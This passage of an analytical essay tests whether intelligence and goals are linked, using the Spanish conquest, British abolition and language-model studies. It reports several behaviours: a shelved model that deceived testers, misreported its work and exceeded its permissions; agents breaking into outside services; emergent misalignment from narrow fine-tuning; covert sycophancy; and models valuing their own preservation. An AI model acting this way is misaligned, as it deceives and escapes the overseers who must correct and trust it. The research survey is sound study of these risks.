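| Local allies | About 80,000 at the siege | It could recruit people, or help one country against another |
| Disease | Smallpox, which spared most Spaniards | It would have to release a disease on purpose |
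| Outside supplies | Men and equipment by sea | It would depend at first on human power stations and chip factories |
| Familiarity | Neither side had known the other existed | People build AI systems and can study them first |
| Motive | Gold, land, rank and converts | Whatever goals it acquired in training |

The Tlaxcalans' alliance with Cortés is the part of the analogy that applies best to AI. They had good reasons for it, since the Spaniards were few and the Aztecs were a constant threat. Spain rewarded them with privileges, but they then spent three centuries under Spanish rule. A government that relied on a powerful AI to defeat a rival could make a similar mistake. The alliance also gives people some reason for hope, because an attacker that needs 80,000 helpers can't win if they refuse. If the Tlaxcalans had turned on Cortés's exhausted army in July 1520, they could probably have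 destroyed it.

Disease is the part of the analogy that applies least well to AI, and the essay mentions it in connection with Pizarro but not Cortés. The native population of central Mexico fell by perhaps 80 to 90 per cent within a century, mainly because of repeated epidemics. This was the greatest harm of the conquest, and the Spaniards didn't intend it, since they lived off native labour and tribute. An AI might also cause unintended harm, but it would do so in some other way, and the history of smallpox doesn't show how likely that is.

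The analogy provides no evidence about motive, which matters most for the pessimistic conclusion. The essay compares the division of Africa with a future under a *misaligned* AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, so it assumes the bad goals that the pessimist needs to establish. Even among the Spaniards, power did not determine what people wanted to do with it. In the Valladolid debate of 1550 and 1551, held before a panel that the king had summoned, Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda defended the conquests, and Bartolomé de las Casas, a bishop who had once held native labourers himself, condemned them.

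### Britain gives up slavery

The 2026 essay also describes plantation slavery as a system that competition kept in place, because any country that gave it up would lose money to its rivals. Britain gave it up anyway and did lose money to them.

British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. An organised campaign against the trade had begun in 1787, but Parliament rejected several motions before banning the trade in 1807. In 1833 it passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the empire. The act took effect on 1 August 1834 and began freeing more than 800,000 people, though most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. The government paid the owners £20 million in compensation, about 5 per cent of a year's GDP, and paid the former slaves nothing.

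Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call Britain's effort to suppress the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral action in modern history. They estimate that from 1808 to 1867 it cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year, and that some 5,000 Britons died in the effort, most of them from disease. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 per cent of national income between 1975 and 1996.

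Very little of the 1.8 per cent was government spending. Patrols, diplomacy and compensation account for 0.14 percentage points, and the rest is lost trade, lost customs revenue and more expensive sugar. The largest item is the business Britain lost by leaving the slave trade, at 0.55 points. (The items listed add up to 1.95 per cent, perhaps because the 0.17 points for lost exports to West Africa overlap with another item.) These losses are evidence about motives because a purely selfish state would have kept the profits, though it may seem odd to call a country generous for giving up the profits of a crime.

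The navy's patrols were expensive too. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that more than 14 per cent of the fleet was on anti-slavery duty at the peak, around 1850. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly. The trade fell much more after Brazil, under British pressure, passed a law against it in 1850.

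### Conscience and sugar

Historians disagree about why Britain did this. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the Caribbean sugar economies were already declining and that abolitionists used moral outrage to hide economic motives. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that abolition went against Britain's economic interests. Kaufmann and Pape side with Drescher and call Williams's theory of decline discredited. British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805 but only 15 per cent by 1850, while rivals that still imported slaves expanded.

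More recent research has revived the economic explanation in a different form. Leon-Ablan (2026), in *Geopolitics and institutional change*, points out that Britain's victories in the Napoleonic Wars added colonies with plenty of unused sugar land. Planters in the older colonies feared the competition, and a ban on importing slaves would slow the new colonies' growth. Between December 1806 and February 1807, many members of Parliament with ties to the Caribbean switched to supporting abolition.

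Enslaved people helped bring about the act of 1833. In the unfinished working paper *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, Leon-Ablan (2024) argues that revolts destroyed property and lowered the price of slaves, which made compensation more attractive to slave owners. Members of Parliament were more likely to vote for abolition if many of their constituents owned slaves in colonies where there had been revolts. Leon-Ablan estimates that the revolts account for 37 to 43 votes.

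But self-interest can't explain everything. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. The planters' fear of new colonies also doesn't explain why Britain kept its patrols going for decades. Gwee and Tan found that ideology was the main influence on how members of Parliament voted on attempts to end the patrols.

The moral motives were also narrower than general benevolence. According to Kaufmann and Pape, most of the core abolitionists were Protestants outside the established Church, who believed God would punish England for slavery and several related evils. The three largest of these groups made up only about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807, but at several points the main political factions needed their support. *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview in Asterisk, adds that some people opposed slavery to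 strengthen the British Empire and others to attack it. Figueroa and Fouka combine the two kinds of explanation in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, arguing that industrialisation gave power to groups that had different values and little to lose from abolition.

This combined explanation seems the most plausible. People with a sincere moral aim succeeded when enough others found that abolition benefited them or did them little harm. If so, abolition is less reassuring about AI than it first appears. The enslaved could make slavery more expensive by revolting, and some people in the stronger society disagreed with its policy. Humans might have no way to put similar pressure on a superintelligence, and a million copies of one AI might all have the same goal.

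### A test of power, not of intelligence

Nobody has good evidence that the Spaniards were born cleverer than the Aztecs, or the British than the Africans they enslaved. The Aztecs had built a city that was probably larger than any in Spain. The stronger societies had better weapons and ships, and some had better organisation, but the gunpowder the Spaniards used was originally a Chinese invention. The Spaniards' advantage in disease, including their immunity to smallpox, was luck rather than mental ability. These cases therefore lack the feature most important to an argument about AI, a difference in intelligence between the two parties.

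A pessimist can answer that technology is a product of intelligence, and that a superintelligence would soon have better technology than ours. That is a reasonable argument about power, the fourth premise of the pessimistic case. The conquest of Mexico gives it some support, since it shows that a small group can bring down a large state if it has better weapons and can exploit the state's enemies. But the conquest doesn't help predict the goals of a more intelligent mind.

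Abolition is also weak evidence that greater intelligence leads to better values. The British of 1833 were born no more intelligent than those of 1733, but their country had reversed its policy on slavery. An optimist may say that they had learned more, which is Aaronson's argument about education. Yet most Britons already thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, according to Kaufmann and Pape, and hardly anyone campaigned against it until the 1780s. Many of the campaigners were religious dissenters, who could not take degrees at Oxford or Cambridge. Learning may have helped, but knowing that slavery was wrong had not been enough to make people act.

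Both sides also chose their cases for their outcomes. Like Cotra's chimpanzee, these cases can show that an outcome is possible but not how often it happens. Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain because it was the most extreme example they could find, and they say history contains only one clear case of such costly moral action by a state.

The verdict can also depend on when the account of a case begins. British ships had carried roughly three million Africans into slavery by 1807, so a history that starts in the 1600s is mostly unfavourable, while one that starts in 1787 looks like moral progress. Both sides can sometimes claim the same event. In 1802 Napoleon sent several thousand Polish soldiers to help crush a revolution by former slaves in what is now Haiti, and some of the Poles changed sides. The 2026 essay lists them among hired soldiers who turned on their employer, but an optimist could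 list them among strong people who took the side of the weak.

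## Language models as direct evidence

The cases so far all involve living things, so applying them to AI requires a reason to think an AI would be similar. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are themselves AI systems. Some of the companies that make them hope to build superintelligence, and would probably use some of the same methods to do it.

Researchers can also change a model's capability and its goals separately, which they can't do with the mothers or conquistadors in the analogies. A language model gets most of its knowledge from learning to predict a large amount of text, and further training then shapes its behaviour. Researchers can compare small and large models that had similar training, or they can alter one model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples.

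Anthropic tested a version of its model Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, this version was better than the previous Opus at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign. A system can therefore lack much of the training that discourages such work and still be very good at it, as the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis predicts.

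No current model is a superintelligence, so trends among these models may not extend to one. Current models may also have no stable final goals. A model can play a helpful assistant in one conversation and a pirate in the next, and it can reliably choose one answer over another without wanting anything for its own sake. In the studies below, a model's "preference" means only a tendency to choose one option over another.

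### Preferences that fit together

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's preferences are consistent with one another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models (18 open-source and five proprietary) which of two events the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because a model with no real preference often gave the same letter every time.

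To turn the choices into a scale, they assumed that each event x has a utility that varies from one answer to the next, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose that x has a mean of 1.5, y has a mean of 0.5 and both variances are 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. Preferences are coherent in this sense if one set of means and variances also predicts choices that the researchers held back.

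Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, had more coherent preferences. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three events, for example by preferring a kayak to a horse, the horse to a parrot and the parrot to the kayak. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. On open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

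Different models' preferences also became more alike as capability rose, which an optimist might see as the beginning of convergence. Only some of these preferences were reassuring, however. More capable models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American ones, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences changed, as instrumental convergence predicts, though Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that current models actively resist such changes.

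The ten-to-one figure may sound worse than it is. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N lives from a given country with the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between the two values of b. With d = 0.23, this number is 10 if a is 0.1, but only about 1.3 if a is 1. A slight preference between countries therefore looks enormous when a model's choices depend only weakly on how many lives are at stake. This insensitivity would also be a fault in a superintelligence, but it is different from a strong bias against Americans.

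The preferences were also fairly easy to change. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the votes of a citizens' assembly simulated by another language model. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. This suggests that training can change a model's preferences without first making the model more capable.

### Does a ranking amount to a goal?

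Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their rankings held despite translation, typing errors and rewording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. Five models chose between outcomes while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. Each model made 122,500 choices from a set of 50 outcomes.

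The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least two settings, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The rankings were least stable for animal welfare, human life and the AI's own preservation, which matter most for safety. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for no region when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or had no task.

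Exchange rates varied most in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and least in Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five models. More capable models may therefore be more coherent within one setting without being more consistent between settings, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They again found coherent rankings, this time in seven newer models, and the rankings predicted about 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to produce an essay, grant proposal, incident report or translation, and told it that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country. Other language models, which didn't know what the sponsor would fund, compared work done for an outcome the model ranked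 high with work done for one it ranked low. They preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models were capable of better work. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. A person who badly wanted to save certain lives would presumably have tried harder without the urging. Still, the outcomes did make some difference. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the models' work to work done with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time. This may result from training models not to help with harmful projects, but it shows that something like a value can affect how well a model works.

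In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. Coherence again increased with capability, so this part of the 2025 result holds up under a more realistic method. However, they note that another team working at the same time found only moderate coherence in models' actual choices. Models seem to have consistent tendencies, but these are still far from the single fixed goal of a paperclip maximiser.

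### Why different models agree

The 20 models also had similar preferences. When they chose among questions from Quora, the rank correlation between two models' preferences for types of question was typically about 0.79. They favoured explaining concepts over making ethical judgements or recommending products. They agreed less about professional tasks, where correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6.

Shared training data could explain much of this likeness, as Mazeika and colleagues suggest. Developers train their models on much of the same text. A model that learns this text more accurately should also pick up its attitudes more accurately, so models would become more alike as they improved even if intelligence had no effect on goals. Growing likeness is therefore about as probable without convergence as with it, which makes it weak evidence for either. Twenty models with such similar training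 also amount to far fewer than 20 independent cases. Separating the two explanations would require capable models trained on very different data.

The shared preferences are not especially good either. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Wang and colleagues put this effect at −310 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Other things being equal, a model would choose such a question over a more comfortable one only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the models avoid the subject when they could have helped by telling the truth. Models also nearly always preferred questions that invited the kind of text they write when given a free choice, although nothing in their training obviously rewards this. These preferences are not sinister, but people did not set out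 to give them to models, and probably would not have chosen the avoidance of unwelcome answers.

### From bad code to bad character

Fine-tuning can change much more than the behaviour it targets. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws and found that the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course. The effect therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

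Other researchers produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three such models on 168 prompts outside the subject of their training, with eight answers to each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the financial one 34.5 per cent and the sports one 27.3 per cent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), training on misaligned examples had this broad effect in every model and subject tested, while training on examples of good behaviour rarely led to misaligned answers.

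One explanation is that training examples serve as evidence about the author the model is imitating. Someone who skilfully gives dangerous medical advice probably means harm, so training on that advice shifts the model towards imitating a malicious author. The model imitates the same author on every subject, so its behaviour changes everywhere. Showing students flawed code doesn't suggest malice, which would explain why the security course made such a difference.

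Evidence from inside the models supports this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports experiments on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in which four unrelated kinds of bad training involved the same component of the model's internal activity, a sort of persona that was there before any fine-tuning. Removing this component during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites related work in which different narrow datasets changed models in nearly the same direction. That work suggests that models learn general bad behaviour more easily than bad behaviour confined to one subject.

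Goals therefore seem to be linked, at least in systems that learn from human writing. This is another problem for the counting argument, since training produces some combinations of goals much more easily than others. It also gives some support to Grace's comparison with faces. If decent behaviour in one area tends to go with decency in others, developers might not need to specify every human value separately. However, the experiments are weaker evidence that good behaviour spreads than that bad behaviour does, because the models mostly behaved well to begin with, which left little room for training on good examples to improve their behaviour in other areas.

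Emergent misalignment is compatible with the likelihood version of the thesis, because it links goals to each other rather than to intelligence. A model trained to give reckless financial advice may become more likely to lie, but that doesn't make a clever model less likely than a stupid one to be reckless. Emergent misalignment also supports the possibility version within the range of current models, because a capable model can have either a good or a bad bundle of goals, and a narrow set of examples can be enough to move it from one towards the other. The bad persona in Qwen was already there before the narrow training, presumably because human writing contains plenty of bad people.

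A few bad examples can't make a model consistently misaligned on every subject. About two thirds to three quarters of the answers in the medical, financial and sports experiment were not misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports that the effect varies across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps to predict which of its answers will be misaligned afterwards.

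### A wrong goal or a hot mess?

The pessimistic argument assumes an AI that pursues the wrong goal steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether more capable models' errors look like that or are merely inconsistent. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its behaviour changes between attempts at the same task. A man who always puts his keys in the wrong drawer has high bias, and one who leaves them somewhere different every night has high variance. The study's measure of incoherence is

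incoherence = variance / error

which runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when none is.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, real programming problems and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. The models usually attempted each at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were, even when comparing long and short attempts at the same question.

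Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that their ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

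Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can be higher in a larger model even when that model's errors are less inconsistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.16 is variance, and a large one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance. Variance has fallen by more than half, but incoherence has risen from 40 to 60 per cent because bias has fallen even more.

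Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some evidence against the view that such systems would be single-minded maximisers, and it would lower p₁, the probability that superhuman systems are goal-directed in the demanding sense. But the study could not have found much evidence of wrong goals, because its main tasks had clear criteria for success, such as passing a set of software tests. The researchers say they saw no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that where such a gap exists, it would come to account for most of the errors of very capable models. Mistakes in a physics exam are also weak evidence about a system's goals.

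Differences between the tasks may explain why preferences become more coherent with capability while errors on hard tasks do not. Mazeika and colleagues asked models for a single letter, whereas small deviations can add up over a long programming task. A model could have settled preferences and still pursue them unreliably. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to make models more reliable. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts at science questions reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts without changing the bias. Averaging would be harder for actions in the world, which an AI often cannot undo, but any bad goals would remain after better error correction had removed the inconsistent errors.

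### What developers find in their strongest models

Developers test their most capable models before release, and their findings became somewhat less reassuring in 2026. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low". Anthropic explained that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same rating three weeks later. In November, the blogger thezvi reported a "low" rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and tentatively agreed with it.

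A low risk rating doesn't show that a model's goals are good, because the risk also depends on what the model can do and who would stop it. A weak or closely watched system could have bad goals and still earn a low rating. The ratings are also a company's judgements of its own products. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review of an earlier model's card, praises the card's thoroughness and does not conclude that the model is unsafe, but it argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it, which makes any good result harder to interpret.

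OpenAI had a worse result with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work.

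If greater capability reliably brought better goals, a more advanced model should not have been worse than its predecessor in these respects. But this is only one comparison, and the two models' training presumably differed in other ways. The faults also look more like excessive eagerness to finish a job than an alien final goal. Still, they were tendencies rather than random slips, so they resemble the effects of a badly chosen training objective more than a hot mess.

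Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would keep the same base model for future versions, investigate the cause, and use further training to reward the right behaviour. These plans suggest that OpenAI does not blame the model's capability and expects to change its conduct while keeping that capability. If this works, it will be another example of how separable capability and conduct are, and a hopeful one.

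The decision also shows why released models are a biased sample. If developers hold back models that fail alignment tests, the models people use are selected cases, like the optimist's one out of ten, and training would seem to produce well-behaved models more often than it does. The filter is also imperfect, since Engadget lists several incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites and services, including Australia's public health insurance system.

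Neither company seems to expect the problem to go away on its own as models improve. OpenAI has said that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety projects.

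## What a fair test would require

People brought most of the cases so far into the debate to make a point. A fair test of whether intelligence and goals are related must meet at least six conditions, and each case fails at least one.

### Six conditions

A test's designer should say in advance which version of the orthogonality thesis it addresses and what result would count against that version. Otherwise almost any result can look like a refutation. *Evidence of value convergence without RLHF*, a LessWrong forum post, describes an experiment on base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to behave well, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method. Asked whether to use a fictional sentient species as unpaid labour, the models advised against it in 82 per cent of 50 trials. The author thinks this directly challenges the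 thesis, but the possibility version allows for minds that object to slavery, and testing the likelihood version requires models at two or more levels of intelligence. Pessimists can make the opposite mistake. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises a "motte and bailey", in which people defend the modest claim that an unfriendly AI is possible and then act as if they had shown that one is likely.

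The designer should choose the cases by a rule written down before looking at how they turned out. The earlier example with ten cases showed that a hand-picked case is weak evidence, and without a rule people argue about whether AI is more like a chimpanzee or a golden retriever. People may also scrutinise favourable cases less. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, a study with a pre-registered analysis, found that people expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral, so a story about a kind genius fits what many of them already believe.

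The scoring method needs the same treatment. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared versions of a language model on how readily they agreed with users. The ranking reversed when the researchers scored the versions' written answers instead of their internal probabilities. The researchers rightly treated this as no result, but a less careful team could have reported whichever ranking it preferred.

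A fair test must also vary intelligence while keeping whatever sets the goals the same. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that values became more tightly clustered in successive generations of three model families, most clearly from GPT-2 to GPT-5. The developers changed the training data and methods along with model size, so this apparent convergence can't be attributed to any one of those changes.

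In a fair test, the stronger party should be able to manage without the weaker one, because a superintelligence might eventually be able to manage without humans. For example, someone who studied how Americans treated their working horses before tractors would have been too optimistic about how long the relationship would last.

A stronger party that needs nothing from a weaker one can still have selfish reasons to treat it well. A landlord who could easily replace a tenant may still mend the roof because the council would fine him otherwise. A fair test has to separate final goals from cooperation that is merely useful, and the obvious way is to remove the reward or penalty and see what changes. The students at Warwick mostly stopped cooperating when another round became less likely. *Value alignment without moral training preliminary evidence* applies the same idea to language models, using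 a fictional scenario that removes every conventional incentive for moral behaviour. This test is weak because a model gives up nothing by offering high-minded advice about imaginary beings.

A fair test should count good and bad outcomes by the same standard, in units that the designer chose beforehand, because the choice of unit can change the result. For example, humans look fairly kind to animals if the test counts surviving species, but terrible if it counts individual animals. The test should also account for missing outcomes, since a developer may shelve a model for behaving badly, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

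### How the six cases score

The scores below are rough judgements of the best evidence for each case, and a reasonable person could score several of them one step higher or lower.

| Condition | Mother and baby | Animals | Selection | Clever people | Societies | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and failing result named | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Cases chosen by a rule | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
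| Intelligence varies, source of goals fixed | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Stronger party could do without the weaker | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Final goals separated from cooperation | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Good and bad outcomes counted alike | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

The mother analogy best meets the requirement about motive, since a mother cares for a baby that she could live without and that can't repay her for years. It doesn't meet the requirement about intelligence, because nobody who cites it compares mothers of different intelligence. Comparing the lioness with the new male lion, or the tame foxes with the aggressive ones, doesn't vary intelligence either, and the foxes also depended on the breeders for food.

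Studies of people are a better test because researchers have measured intelligence and counted everyone in the sample. But researchers still can't assign intelligence at random, and most of the people they study have something to fear from treating others badly. Language models fail as a fair test for a similar reason, since a developer can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves.

### Reference classes in place of chosen analogies

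*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) was an early attempt to replace chosen analogies with reference classes. Freitas-Groff wanted starting probabilities for human extinction caused by a superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), and an estimate of how much of the resources now available to people it would end up controlling. He knew of no earlier attempt, called his own rough, and expected to revise it.

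He collected six classes of past events to which the arrival of a superhuman AI might belong. The table gives his estimates, in per cent, for its first fifty years. Each cell shows a weighted arithmetic mean, followed by a weighted geometric mean in brackets.

| Reference class | Human extinction | AI control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7 (0.5) | 6.0 (0.01) |
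| Known threats to human survival | 0.005 (0.0004) | – |
| Governments and companies | – | 20 (29) |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9 (2.8) | 14 (9) |
| AI systems so far | 0.07 (0.14) | 31 (56) |
| Defective products | 2.3 (0.06) | – |
| All classes combined | 3.8 (0.03) | 16 (26) |

The arithmetic and geometric means can differ greatly. For two invented estimates of 10 per cent and 0.001 per cent, the arithmetic mean is about 5 per cent, because the larger estimate dominates. The geometric mean, calculated by multiplying the odds and taking the square root, is about 0.1 per cent. Freitas-Groff reports both and doesn't choose between them. Depending on how he combines the classes, his estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, and from 5 to 60 per cent for control of resources. He gives the most weight to the arrival of a more capable species, followed by known threats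 such as asteroids and biological weapons.

Even a test that uses only one reference class can give very different estimates from the same facts, depending on which class is chosen. About half of megafauna species, such as mammoths and giant sloths, died out after humans reached them. If the class is humans, the estimate is 50 per cent. If it is great apes, the estimate falls to 6.25 per cent, because only one of the eight species has caused such extinctions. For all 450 or so primates, it is 0.11 per cent.

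The estimate from inventions works differently. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which puts the average chance of extinction at one half before any evidence comes in. After n threatening inventions that killed nobody off completely, the estimate becomes

0.5 / (n + 1)

With ten kinds of invention this is 0.5/11, or about 4.5 per cent, which matches one of his ten-year figures. The number depends heavily on what counts as threatening and on the starting assumption. He suggests treating it as an upper bound, because it leaves out everything else we know, including how long humans have survived.

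Critics of this approach call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a new class. Freitas-Groff accepts that there are many possible classes. He answers that some are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to get an extreme number. Only the megafauna give a probability of extinction above 50 per cent. Yudkowsky had also complained that people use reference classes to end an argument, and Freitas-Groff agrees that they should only start one. His defence seems fair, but it means that the combined figures deserve less attention than the spread of estimates, which covers several orders of magnitude.

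Other objections concern particular classes. Asteroids don't pursue goals, so they may be a poor guide to something that does. Humans could not have observed their own extinction, which makes our record of survival less reassuring than it looks. And humans wiped out other species partly by hunting them or bringing disease, which an AI might not do. He replies that these are all ways of expanding without regard to one's neighbours. He adds that humans seem to have wiped out 62 to 80 per cent of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, compared with 11 to 26 per cent in Africa and Eurasia.

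The arithmetic also needs checking. His average for AI's share of the economy after fifty years is about 31 per cent, but every figure in the list behind it is above 50 per cent. The column on control mixes different measures, with chances of transforming the world for inventions and shares of resources for governments.

The exercise tests the thesis better than anecdotes do because it lists its classes and reports both good and bad outcomes. But it estimates outcomes, which depend on power as well as goals. Freitas-Groff notes that an AI in control of resources could even increase human potential.

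### An experiment with trained models

Researchers could meet more of the conditions by training language models to pursue chosen goals. Suppose a team trains five base models, each several times larger than the last, on the same text and by the same method. It then trains three copies of each model towards each of eight harmless goals, such as getting more people to play chess, saving paper, planting trees or preserving old buildings. This makes 120 models. Another three copies of each base model, 15 in all, get the same amount of training on neutral material.

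*Propensity Inference* (2026) used a partly similar design, drawing goals at random from a set of eight and testing 23 models. But it gave the models their goals as instructions, which are more like jobs than final goals. The effects of the different goals were hard to interpret but more consistent within a family of models than between families, which is a good reason to use several sizes of one family.

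The best available method for instilling the goals is probably *Open Character Training* (2025), which trained 11 personas into three open models using examples and reflections that the models wrote themselves. These personas were more robust than ones created by instructions or by adjusting a model's internal activity. *EigenBench* (2025) tested one of them, a "loving" character, by comparing six models against the written principles behind it. The original Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, and the two highest scorers were the trained version and a version that had only been given the principles beforehand. A single score therefore doesn't show whether a goal is firmly established, and the team would need three other measurements.

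The first is the loss of capability. All eight goals must be about equally achievable, or a model might look stupid only because its task was hard. Arbital gives the extreme example of an agent that wants a certain scrambled code for the state of the universe to come out as zero, which nobody would know how to bring about even for a huge reward. The team could adapt Arbital's story of aliens who pay for paperclips by offering an ordinary model points for promoting chess and comparing it with a model of the same size that has learned to want more chess. If the second model does worse, the goal itself reduces capability, which would be evidence against Arbital's strong form of the thesis. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) reports related measurements of models after training chosen values into them. It also reports that training one value changed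 others, sometimes including contrasting ones, and that every value tried made the models more flattering. The team would have to look for side effects like these.

The experiment should next measure whether what the model learned survives further training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) trained a model to have compassion for animals, then found that further training in general helpfulness weakened the compassion considerably, while training in programming left it intact. The paper tested one model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and calls for tests at other sizes, which this experiment would supply. Another useful measure is the flip rate in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which tracks how readily a model's preferences reverse when researchers push against them. The team should also repeat its tests in several languages, since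 Anthropic found that Claude emphasises warmth more in Arabic and Hindi and rigour more in English and Russian.

The last measurement is whether the goals drift together as size grows. Give every model the same set of choices. Let D be how often two models with different goals disagree, and W how often two copies with the same goal disagree. The separation between goals is then

S = D − W

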